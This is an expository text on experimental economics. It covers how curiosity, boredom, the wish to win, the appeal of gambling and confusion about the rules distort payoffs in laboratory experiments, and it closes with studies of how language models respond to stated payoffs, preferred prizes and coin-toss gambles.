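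How much participants paid for the information is harder to determine. Someone sure of finishing third gave up a quarter of their pay by choosing the split by performance. But someone who thought all five ranks equally likely could expect 20 percent either way, because the five shares average 20 percent. Participants who expected to perform exactly at the average, many of whom may have had little money to lose, changed their choices the most, from 26 to 67 percent in the first experiment and from 24 to 72 percent in the second.

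Participants who expected to be below average could expect to earn less from the split by performance than from the equal split. Across both experiments, 21 percent of them chose the split by performance in the control groups and 38 percent did when the equal split hid their rank, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Curiosity about rank therefore seems strong enough to outweigh a mild preference for equality, but there is less evidence that it outweighs money.

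In *Student Demand For Relative Performance Feedback* (2023), 10 percent of students in an introductory economics class were willing to pay to avoid learning their rank on a midterm exam. *The demand for and avoidance of information* suggests that people do this because they seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid it about questions they don't.

Curiosity can also change the value of a token, which should be worth only what the experimenter pays for it. Ritschel's (2019) dissertation, *Social Preferences, Behavioral Rules, and Response Times*, describes a 2005 experiment by Van de Ven and colleagues in which sellers held tokens with an unknown exchange rate. Sellers who would not learn the rate if they sold their token asked for significantly higher prices than sellers who would learn it either way. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler avoided this problem in their token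 markets by printing each token's value on the student's form.

### Trading to have something to do

People who sign up for a market experiment expect to trade, and may trade even when they have nothing to gain. This possibility came up in research on price bubbles. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams created a laboratory market for an asset that paid a dividend at the end of each period and was worthless after the last one.

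Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, use a version with 15 periods. Each period, the asset pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 francs (the laboratory's currency) with equal chance. The average dividend is 24 francs, so the asset is worth 15 · 24 = 360 francs at the start and 24 francs less after each period. Prices in such markets usually rise far above this value and then crash.

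One explanation for bubbles is speculation. A trader might pay 500 francs for an asset worth 360, hoping to sell it for 600. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative bubbles in experimental asset markets*, tested this by making each subject either a buyer or a seller, so that nobody could resell, and found that bubbles still formed.

Lei and colleagues also proposed the "active participation hypothesis", that subjects trade partly because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. In some sessions they opened a second market alongside the asset market to give subjects another activity. They concluded that the lack of other activities caused much of the trading during bubbles.

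The original sessions are hard to compare. Only three used the resale ban alone, and the ratio of cash to assets varied from 1 to almost 28 across the experiment. Other researchers have since found that more cash leads to larger bubbles. Tucker and Xu kept this ratio constant and ran 32 markets with 250 subjects in New Zealand.

Their second market offered subjects an alternative to the asset, a good with assigned values and costs like the cards in the first section. At the predicted price of about 675 francs, a typical buyer or seller could earn around 175 francs per period. Opening this market significantly reduced trading in the asset, as the active participation hypothesis predicts. But irrational purchases and large bubbles persisted, even when subjects could not resell the asset.

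In markets without resale, a buyer who pays more than the maximum remaining dividends is certain to lose money. In period 7, nine dividends remain, worth at most 9 · 60 = 540 francs in total. When subjects could not resell and had no second market, average prices exceeded the maximum remaining dividends from period 7 onwards. The instructions did not prevent these purchases, even though every subject had answered a comprehension quiz correctly and traded in a practice period.

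If boredom had been the only cause of the bubbles, the second market should have eliminated them. Confusion probably contributed, but Tucker and Xu also blame the ban on resale. Buyers start with cash and no assets, so they can only buy in the asset market. In an earlier experiment, Tucker and Xu removed the motive to speculate without restricting traders to one role, and the bubbles largely disappeared.

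Giving subjects something else to do reduces their wish to act, even when the pay for the original task stays the same. These experiments did not measure how much money subjects would give up to avoid sitting idle, so it is unclear whether higher pay would work as well.

### Bidding for a prize worth nothing

The wish to win was one of the three explanations given in the first section for a high auction bid. An experimenter can isolate it by offering a prize that has no value.

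Consider a contest in which two players buy tickets for one dollar each and a random draw picks the winning ticket. Both players pay for their tickets, win or lose. If one player spends b and the other spends c, the first wins with probability b/(b + c). Suppose the prize is worth V and winning is itself worth w to each player. Each then maximises

(V + w) · b/(b + c) − b,

and in equilibrium both spend (V + w)/4. With a 100-dollar prize, players who don't care about winning spend 25 dollars each, while players with w = 20 spend 30. When the prize is worth nothing, the first pair should spend nothing and the second pair 5 dollars each. The spending on a worthless prize therefore reveals how much the players value winning.

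The economist Roman Sheremeta ran a test of this kind in 2010. Many subjects made costly bids for a prize worth nothing, and the same subjects tended to overbid for real prizes. Enjoyment of winning would explain both results.

Confusion about the strategy is less likely to explain bids on a worthless prize than bids on a real one, because no strategy can make a bid on a worthless prize profitable. But the link between the two kinds of bid is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careless subject who always bids something would bid on a worthless prize and might also overbid for a real one.

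As in the auction, higher stakes could help separate the two. Players who value winning itself at 20 dollars spend 5 dollars too much whatever the size of the prize. That excess is 20 percent of the standard bid for a 100-dollar prize but only 2 percent for a 1,000-dollar prize.

Wanting to win is also different from wanting to know whether one has won. In the second experiment on performance curiosity, a third group of 90 participants could choose the equal split and still learn whether they had come first and how many sums the winner had solved, but not the rest of the ranking. Sixty percent of them chose the split by performance, about halfway between the rates in the other two groups. Learning whether they had won evidently satisfied only part of their curiosity.

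### The pull of gambling itself

Blaise Pascal observed in the seventeenth century that a habitual gambler would be miserable if someone gave him his likely winnings each morning on condition that he did not play. Albers, Pope and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence for Attractions to Chance*, tested whether people enjoy the suspense of a gamble apart from the money. They offered 36 German students a sum in marks, either for certain or together with a roulette bet. The students chose an amount X, which they would gain on red and lose on black.

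The bet does not change the average payoff, so a risk-neutral student has no reason to want it and a risk-averse one should refuse it. All but one student bet at some of the amounts offered.

The table lists the median bets and, in the last column, how much a subject with the square-root utility from the first section would give up by making the same bet. With 100 marks and a bet of 50, for example, the expected utility is ½ · (√150 + √50) = 9.66. The certainty equivalent is 9.66², or 93.3 marks, so the bet costs the subject the equivalent of 6.7 marks.

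| Sure amount in marks | Median bet | Cost to a square-root subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

The bets up to 1,000 marks would make sense for such a subject if the excitement were worth 5 to 10 marks. That value only doubles while the sure amount grows a hundredfold, which suggests that higher stakes can outweigh this motive.

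The payment method weakens this conclusion. For small amounts, the experimenters paid one randomly chosen student per question. They could not afford to pay the large amounts, so they filled in coupons for a public lottery and promised to pay if the coupons won, but none did. The answers about 100,000 marks were therefore close to hypothetical.

The students' other answers do not fit a simple liking for risk, which would also explain the bets. When Albers and colleagues asked how much money was as good as an even chance of a prize or nothing, the answers generally pointed to risk aversion. They did not pay the students for these answers because they believed that the usual payment methods would distort them.

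They also changed when the students would learn the result of their bets. The wheel could turn immediately after the session, just before an oral exam or just after it. If students bet for the suspense, they should want less of it when an exam is already making them tense. Compared with their original bets, most students bet less when the wheel was to turn just before the exam, and nobody bet more. When it was to turn just after the exam, about half kept the same bets and six raised them.

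The money and the odds were the same each time, so neither the curvature of utility nor a fixed misunderstanding of the bet can explain the change. But students may have wanted to avoid a distraction before the exam. Two of the experimenters were also the examiners, so some students may not have wanted to look like keen gamblers just before being graded.

If people enjoy suspense, that can also distort the random-price procedure that Cason and Plott used with their 2-dollar cards. When the object for sale is a gamble, the asking price affects how likely the subject is to keep the gamble and play it, so a subject who likes or dislikes the suspense may adjust the price. Albers and colleagues compared these prices with the range of sums that subjects considered as good as the gamble, and about 40 percent of the prices fell outside that range. They attribute the mismatch to suspense, but subjects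 who misunderstood the procedure could also have produced it.

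## Telling a motive from a misunderstanding

A subject who passes up money may want something else more, or may not realise they are passing it up. The students who paid for useless information and the traders who overpaid for an asset could have done so for either reason. A motive will probably also affect choices outside the laboratory, while a misunderstanding may disappear once somebody explains the rules better. Economists have tried hardest to separate the two in the public goods game.

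### A game in which mistakes look like kindness

In a typical version, each of five players gets 60 tokens. Players earn 1 cent for each token they keep. Each token put into the shared pot earns half a cent for every member of the group, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore costs a player half a cent and gives the other four players a total of 2 cents.

If everyone keeps all their tokens, each player earns 60 cents, and if everyone contributes them all, each earns 150. But a player who keeps all 60 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs earns 60 + 120 = 180 cents, and the others earn 120. Keeping every token pays best whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money contributes nothing, which economists call free riding.

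Subjects usually contribute about half of their tokens at first and 15 to 25 percent by the tenth round. Half is also what they would contribute on average if they picked a number at random. Selfish subjects are predicted to contribute nothing, so any mistake they make is a contribution and looks like generosity.

### Paying by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to remove the reasons for kindness so that only mistakes remained. Forty students played the game above, but each was paid according to how their earnings ranked in their group of five. The highest earner got 95 cents, and the others got 87, 80, 73 and 65. Keeping every token was still the best way to finish first. Because the payments always totaled $4, contributing could not make the group richer. Andreoni treated anyone who still contributed as confused.

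Another 40 students played the ordinary game. Seeing one's rank might change behaviour by itself, so a third set of 40 saw their ranks but received the ordinary pay. Everyone played ten rounds and joined a new group each round.

| Subjects who contributed something | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Ordinary pay, ranks shown | 90% | 65% | 35% |
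| Pay by rank | 65% | 20% | 7.5% |

In round 5, 75 percent of subjects contributed in the ordinary game, and 20 percent contributed even when their pay depended on rank. Andreoni therefore attributes 20 of the 75 percentage points to confusion. He attributes another 45 points, the gap between the two groups that saw their ranks, to kindness. The remaining 10 points could be either. Averaged over the ten rounds, confusion accounts for 33 percent of cooperation and kindness for 43 percent, with 23 percent unclear.

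Confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperation in the first round and 14 percent in the last. Kindness grew until the middle of the experiment and then declined. Andreoni suggests that some subjects worked out the game, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others did not join in.

These shares count anyone who contributed at all. Counting tokens instead is much less conclusive. Subjects contributed 44.1 percent of their tokens in the ordinary game, 22.8 percent when they saw their ranks, and 12.6 percent when rank determined their pay. Confusion therefore accounts for 28 percent of contributions and kindness for 23 percent, while the other 48 percent could be either. Showing subjects their rank roughly halved their contributions, perhaps because it made the incentives clearer or because it made them want to win.

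The design also misclassifies some people. One student whose pay depended on rank kept everything for the first half of the experiment, then contributed everything to "give others a chance". Andreoni's method counts this student as confused. And paying by rank complicates the rules, which could cause confusion that the ordinary game does not.

### Computer partners

A simpler way to remove the reasons for kindness is to replace the other players with computers. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 20 students who played in groups of four with 32 who each played with three computers, so that no other person in the group could benefit from their contributions. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance and told each subject the total before the subject decided.

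Subjects contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 percent when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban divide the second figure by the first and attribute 54 percent of contributions to confusion.

They disagree with Andreoni about why cooperation declines. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent when subjects played with computers, but only from 62 to 51 percent when they played with people. If confusion fell equally in both games, it can explain the whole decline, without assuming that kind subjects gave less because others disappointed them. But the human figures come from only five groups, and those groups stayed together, so members could encourage each other to keep contributing. Andreoni's subjects met new people every round.

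Later experiments asked subjects how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Economists usually assume that people who contribute more when others do, called conditional cooperators, care about fairness. Burton-Chellew et al. (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people play with computers and found the same types of player as in games with humans. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, even though they had answered questions meant to check their understanding of the rules. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

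The experiment doesn't give a percentage like Houser and Kurzban's, but it suggests that confusion could produce nearly all of the usual pattern. The lead author, Max Burton-Chellew, said in the University of Oxford's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* that many of these players seemed to think generosity would make them money.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, then had 845 people decide how much to contribute with human partners and with computer partners. They told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant would earn anything. Participants contributed 34 percent of their money on average with people and 30 percent with computers. Someone who cares about fairness and understands the game should match people's contributions but give computers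 nothing. Only 7 percent did that, while 65 percent were conditional cooperators with both.

The 89 percent is much higher than Houser and Kurzban's 54, probably in part because of how the questions were asked. A form with a separate box for each possible group contribution suggests that the answers should differ, and participants who answer only once have no chance to learn. The values already in the boxes also influenced people. Only one of 64 participants changed every box to zero for the computers when the form was pre-filled with the maximum contribution, compared with 19 of 64 who gave the computers nothing when it was pre-filled with zeros.

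### Kindness towards computers

All of these estimates assume that nobody has a social reason to contribute when the partners are machines. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge some exceptions. A subject might want to save the experimenter money, avoid looking greedy, or disbelieve the instructions. (Saving the experimenter money would be an odd reason to contribute, but it is a motive and not a mistake.)

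People may also respond to computers as they do to other people. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and each earns more by refusing. Players cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but significantly less often with a roulette wheel. If computers trigger social habits, some contributions to computer players come from habit, and treating them all as confusion overstates how confused people are.

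However, those players knew nothing about how the computer worked, and the study suggests they thought it could respond to their earlier choices. A player who expects a machine to reciprocate has a selfish reason to cooperate. That expectation would be a wrong belief about the game, and so a kind of confusion. A roulette wheel obviously can't respond to past choices, which would explain why people stopped cooperating with it even if they feel nothing for computers.

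The wording of instructions can also help distinguish a motive from a misunderstanding. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, cite an experiment in which people gave computers less when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". If people were giving out of social habit, they should have given at least as much when the instructions said "donations". The word "investments" may have made them expect a profit.

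Burton-Chellew and colleagues point out that their participants read dry instructions and saw no lifelike robot. They add that an instinct to cooperate strong enough to misfire with computers could also misfire with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so contributions still wouldn't reliably measure what people want. This is a fair point about measurement, but in making it they give up the claim that contributors are confused about their pay. To correct the problem, an experimenter would need to know whether contributors misread the instructions or cooperated out of habit, since better instructions can fix a misreading but perhaps not a habit.

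### What counts as understanding

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to eliminate confusion by training their subjects more thoroughly and requiring them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. The subjects then contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences matter more than confusion when people play with people, and that social norms may explain most of what subjects gave to computers.

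The disagreement that followed concerned two questions. Wang and colleagues told subjects that the rest of the group had contributed 30 units and asked how much to contribute to maximise one's own benefit. Only 2.5 percent got this wrong in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second. The 2016 study had asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of subjects in Wang's second experiment thought it did.

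A subject can get the first question right and the second wrong. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some subjects know that contributing nothing is best for them once the others have contributed, but believe their own contribution can influence the others in the same round. Such a subject would contribute for selfish reasons. Other subjects have also found the first question harder than Wang's did. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 40 percent of 2,042 people answered a similar question incorrectly, although they too had passed a quiz.

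Fosgaard and Wengström object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, so nobody can tell how much confusion the training removed. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. Their experiments show that, after careful training, people treat human partners differently. This difference is hard to explain by confusion alone, but it doesn't show that the trained subjects understood the game.

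Smith noted in *Method in Experiment* that experimenters say subjects understand the instructions when the subjects give the answers the experimenter wants. But a subject can pass a quiz without seeing the game as the experimenter sees it.

### A wrong price that looks like a preference

In the public goods game, either kindness or confusion could plausibly explain contributions. Cason and Plott's 2014 experiment largely ruled out kindness by asking subjects to name a selling price for a card worth exactly 2 dollars.

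Consider a subject who wants only money but thinks a successful seller receives the asking price instead of the randomly drawn one. Suppose the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a top price T. Asking for a price a then seems to be worth

a · (T − a)/T + 2 · a/T,

because the subject expects to sell at a if the draw is higher and to exchange the card for 2 dollars if it is lower. This is largest at a = (T + 2)/2.

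| Top of the range | Asking price under the misreading | Average loss under the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $3 | 12.5 cents |
| $6 | $4 | 33.3 cents |
| $8 | $5 | 56.3 cents |

An economist who didn't know what the card was worth would conclude that the subject valued it at up to 5 dollars, and that this value depended on the range of the draw. If the object were a mug, the high price would look like attachment to one's own property, and its dependence on the range would look like an unstable preference. The subject in this example has neither, and Cason and Plott could recognise the mistake because they had assigned the card's value.

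Their results only partly fit this account, since fewer than half of the subjects made choices that suggested this mistake. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* proposes a stricter check, which compares people's behaviour under the random-price procedure with their behaviour in the task they supposedly mistake it for. A subject who confuses the two should behave similarly in both. Without such a check, researchers can explain away a failed prediction as a misunderstanding just as easily as they can attribute it to an unobserved taste.

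*The control of game form recognition in experiments* examines another simple game. Two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so 30 wins. The lower number always wins, so zero can never lose, but most people choose a higher number. The paper traces these mistakes to the experiment's instructions and procedures, while other researchers had taken them as a sign that people cannot think strategically.

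### Measuring a motive in points

Suppose now that a subject understands the rules but has a motive the experimenter did not assign. Let h be the worth to the subject of following that motive once, D the number of points the subject gives up by doing so, and k the worth of one point. The subject follows the motive when

h > k · D.

An experimenter can measure how strong the motive is by varying D. In a public goods game, suppose a token in the pot earns 5 points for each member of the group, and the experimenter changes what a kept token earns. If a kept token earns 10 points, a subject who contributes it gives up 5 points. If a subject contributes when a kept token earns 12 points but not when it earns 13, the subject is willing to give up 7 points but not 8, so h/k lies between 7 and 8.

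This measures the motive in points. If the experimenter exchanges each point for a tenth of a cent, and the subject knows and believes this, k is a tenth of a cent and contributing one token is worth between 0.7 and 0.8 cents to the subject. If each point were worth half a cent, a subject with the same motive would stop at 1.4 to 1.6 points. Someone who compared only the points would think the motive had fallen to a fifth of its strength.

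When nobody exchanges the points for anything, k is just how much the subject happens to care about points. A subject with h = 40 and k = 1 makes the same choices as one with h = 2 and k = 0.05, because both will give up at most 40 points for the motive. The first cares much more about both, but an experimenter can't learn this from more choices between the motive and the points. The experimenter can still compare two motives in the same subject, as long as k stays the same. If the subject will give up at most 40 points for one and 10 for the other, the first is worth four times as much to them.

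Real subjects also make random errors, so they switch gradually. A common model is

probability of following the motive = 1 / [1 + exp(−(h − kD)/s)],

where s is the size of the errors. The probability is one half where D = h/k, so the switching point remains measurable. The steepness of the curve depends on k/s. A subject whose choices hardly change with D may therefore care little about points or may just be careless.

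A subject who misreads the choice as costing only half of D will give up twice as many points, and so seem to have a motive twice as strong. One who believes that contributing earns money will contribute at any D, even with h = 0. Varying D should reveal this second subject, because someone with a motive of fixed strength stops contributing once D is large enough. But a concern for fairness that grows with the stakes, like envy in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, may have no such limit either.

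### What a failed prediction can show

In *Method in Experiment*, Smith explains why this ambiguity arises in every test of a theory. An experimenter derives a prediction from a hypothesis H, but needs further assumptions A to test it. If the prediction fails, the experimenter learns only that H and A cannot both be true. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

In the public goods game, the hypothesis H could be that players choose whatever best serves their preferences. The assumptions A include that the payments gave players the preferences the experimenter intended and that players understood the rules. A contribution contradicts H and A taken together, but the experimenter cannot tell from the contribution whether to reject H or one of the assumptions in A.

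Physicists have the same problem. In 1905 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons that contradicted Einstein's new theory of relativity. Einstein accepted that the discrepancy was larger than the known errors, but thought it could come from either an unrecognised error or a flaw in the theory. The measurements could not settle which it was until somebody improved the apparatus. Alfred Bucherer later found a problem with Kaufmann's experiments and got results that supported Einstein.

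Economists often blame a failed prediction on low pay, but Smith shows that raising the pay does not solve the problem. If the prediction still fails, a defender of the theory can ask for even higher pay, which makes the theory impossible to refute. If the prediction succeeds once pay is n times as high, the experimenter has found a value for n that the theory did not provide.

In the model above, multiplying the pay by n raises the worth of a point to nk, and the subject stops following the motive when n reaches h/(kD). For example, a subject with a motive worth 3 dollars that costs 50 cents to follow should stop following it when pay is six times as high. The multiplier at which the subject stops therefore measures the motive, provided the subject understands the rules and h stays fixed. Smith likewise wants theorists to include the effect of pay in their models instead of only complaining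 that the pay was too low.

### Comparing the remedies

Higher pay works best against a motive with a fixed value, such as a small pleasure in winning. But if all payments in the public goods game are multiplied by ten, a contribution still costs the contributor a quarter of what the other players gain, so a subject who values other people's money at more than a quarter of their own will contribute at any stakes. A subject who has misread the rules may also keep contributing, so raising the pay can fail to stop either of them.

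Practice should correct misreadings if subjects can see how their choices affect their earnings, but this is harder in some games than in others. In the version with 60 tokens, a player's own decision changes their earnings by at most 30 cents, while the other four players' decisions can change them by up to 120 cents, so the player controls only 20 percent of the range. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West analysed 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants and found that contributions fell faster when players controlled more of their own earnings, as one would expect if they were learning by trial and error.

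They also ran a game in which players put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. When players controlled 43 percent of the range, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. When they controlled 11 or 12 percent, contributions ended slightly above half, so on average the players had learned nothing. Generosity also doesn't easily explain why people initially contributed only about 66 percent in ten games where contributing everything was best for both the player and the group.

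However, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also used a game with limited information and found that simple learning could not produce the decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Learning and conditional cooperation are hard to tell apart because feedback usually shows subjects both their own earnings and what others contributed. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated these two kinds of feedback and found that contributions fell most when subjects saw their own earnings.

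Practice can also affect people's choices in ways other than improving their understanding. Letting people play ten rounds without meeting the same partner twice takes about 20 subjects, and Smith cites trust games in which people trusted each other less in sessions of 24 than in sessions of 12. Selfish choices in late rounds might therefore be due to the larger group, disappointment or learning. People can also learn which choice pays best without learning why, so they may be confused again when the game changes.

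Replacing human partners with computers keeps the payment rule but removes the people who could benefit, so it helps estimate how much of a result needs a social explanation. Computers cannot replace people when the experiment is about how people treat each other, and they may change how well subjects understand the rules. Houser and Kurzban thought their computer game was easier to understand than the human one, which would make their estimate of confusion too low.

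A less obvious weakness of subtracting one game from the other is that a subject may be both confused and kind. Suppose someone who misread the rules contributes 30 tokens to computers and 30 to people. The subtraction attributes all 30 to confusion. But if the experimenter explained the rules, the subject might stop contributing to computers and still give people 30 tokens out of kindness. So even if this method attributes 54 percent of contributions to confusion, removing the confusion might not reduce cooperation between people by 54 percent.

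Experimenters can measure homegrown preferences and include them in the theory instead of trying to suppress them. Goeree et al. (2002) estimated altruism and decision errors together in a public goods game, and found that altruism varied somewhat between people, and more among men. This approach suits motives that are stable and too expensive to outweigh with pay. But it gives up some of the advantage of induced value, because the experimenter has to estimate part of the preferences that the payment was supposed to assign. If subjects consistently misread the rules, as some of Cason and Plott's did, a model with only random errors will record the misreading as a preference.

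Experimenters can make random errors easier to separate from kindness by setting the payoffs so that the selfish choice lies in the middle of the scale. Mistakes then go in both directions and partly cancel out, but they can also hide real kindness. Andreoni ran such an experiment in 1993, with and without a tax that went towards the public good. Selfish subjects should have made the same total contribution either way, while subjects who enjoyed giving should have contributed more in total with the tax. The two groups differed significantly, as expected if some subjects enjoyed giving, but neither differed significantly from the selfish prediction. An experimenter who had run only one version might have concluded that nobody was being kind.

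## Stated payoffs and assigned risk attitudes in language models

An experimenter who pays people in points can make each point worth more by exchanging it for more money. A language model is usually just told about its points in the prompt, and nobody pays anything afterwards. In the previous section's framework, a subject follows a motive when h > k · D, where k is the worth of one point to the subject. With a language model, the experimenter still sets D but no longer controls k.

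If one prompt promises a cent per point and another promises ten cents, k is ten times as high under the second for a paid human who believes the promise. For a language model, the two promises differ by a few characters of text, and k could rise, fall or stay the same. Raising the pay, economists' usual remedy for a lack of dominance, therefore has no guaranteed effect on a model.

Payoffs can guide choices even when no one receives them. The Cornell students who traded tokens with hypothetical values made nearly all the predicted trades, because they had no other reason to want or keep a token. An experimenter can also tell a model to earn as many points as possible. But earning points is then the task itself, so a high score shows that the model followed the instruction, as it might have if told to maximize any other quantity.

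### Whether promised pay matters

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models a standard test of consistency. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and a random draw determined which account would pay. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single utility function could have produced all 25 choices. The prompt included a payment rule like those in human experiments, under which one randomly chosen round would count.

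GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 for consistency, and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.980 and 0.953. Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. Removing the hypothetical pay made no substantial difference to any of the four models. Raising the stakes lowered Qwen's consistency, whereas an experimenter would hope for it to increase.

Question format had a far larger effect on the small models. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 rounds into one message, Qwen's score fell from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's from 0.953 to 0.841.

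A high score is weak evidence that the payoffs affect a model's choices. A model that put 50 points into each account every time would score a perfect 1, because always spending half the budget on each good maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, which is a standard utility function. Such a model's choices could be independent of both the exchange rates and the payoffs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that leaving the usual payment rule out of the prompt would change little, since a language model has less reason than a person to misreport, but they advise keeping it so that results are comparable with human ones. Preventing misreporting is only one purpose of incentives, however. In an induced-value experiment, the payment also gives subjects the preference, and a subject without a preference cannot honestly report one.

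An effect of pay might be easier to find in performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. They compared a neutral control prompt with four others that varied whether the model was offered money for each correct answer and whether it was told to behave like a human participant. None of the four detectably changed performance.

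However, these tasks left little room for extra effort. With the neutral prompt, the models averaged 100 percent on addition and at least 90 percent on three other tasks, so pay could hardly have raised those scores. They averaged only 25 percent on sudoku and 27 percent on counting zeros, but Belotti and colleagues attribute such failures largely to the limits of the models' abilities. The researchers also capped the length of every answer and set models with adjustable reasoning to a high level, which left few ways for effort to increase in response to pay.

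### Preferred prizes and better writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoided both problems by using writing tasks, on which models can visibly do better or worse, and prizes that the models themselves had ranked.

Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or another, or adopting one policy or another. Rankings estimated separately for each model from these choices correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices held back from the estimation. The models therefore had preferences by the usual standard of revealed preference.

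Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman wrote two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcome tied to each.

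| Comparison | First entry judged better |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Added exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent, from 8,400 pairs before excluding ties, is indistinguishable from chance. Prizes far apart in a model's ranking made no more difference than prizes close together, and models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either.

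The exhortation shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Some of that improvement may just be length, which the judges tended to favour. Exhortation made the failure reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred prize added fewer than two words.

The models wrote worse when the prize was for a harmful cause, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that promised consequences don't matter. But developers train models not to assist with harm, so the harmful cause may have worked as a cue about how to behave, much like the words "world-class". A prize that the model merely ranks higher doesn't give such a cue.

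Economists expect a human subject who chooses 20 dollars over 10 to work harder for 20 dollars as well. Zhou and Ackerman found that a language model can rank one outcome above another without working harder for it. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that an outcome the model ranks higher will work as an incentive. Their prompts omitted how much an improvement in the writing would raise the chance of winning, so the prize was not fully salient, but the exhortation also worked without that information.

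### A coin toss for 20 tokens

Choosing between gambles requires a preference over the stated payoffs but no extra effort. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) told models that they were playing a choice game and had them choose between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and asked about each amount 50 times. The tokens had no stated use.

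They then fitted a curve to the share of sure choices and took the sure amount at which the curve crossed 50 percent as the certainty equivalent. The toss pays 10 tokens on average. If a model chooses the toss over a sure 9 tokens but chooses a sure 10 tokens over the toss, its curve crosses 50 percent halfway between, at 9.5. An estimate of about 9.5 therefore counts as risk neutral in this experiment.

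OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that value over successive versions, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less regularly. The certainty equivalent was 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini but 7.06 for the later GPT-5.4 nano. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The most likely explanation is that newer models calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when Mikaelson and colleagues showed all the sure amounts together or asked for an explanation before the answer, both of which make the calculation easier. Calculating would make answers steadier as well as more neutral, because the result is the same however the question is worded.

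A larger test measured how stable the choices of four recent models were. The table shows the spread of the certainty equivalent when the same prompt was repeated, and its largest change when two details of the presentation varied. All figures are in tokens, and larger numbers mean less stable choices.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order of the two options | Amounts shown together or separately |
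|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models by Mikaelson and colleagues' own measures, although they describe it as much more stable than the others. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately.

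Consistent answers are not always risk neutral, though. In some stories with a fixed threshold, such as a bridge that closes if a number falls too low, models were consistently cautious however the question was worded. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models are consistent whenever the situation points to a single rule, whether that rule is to maximise the average or never to cross the threshold.

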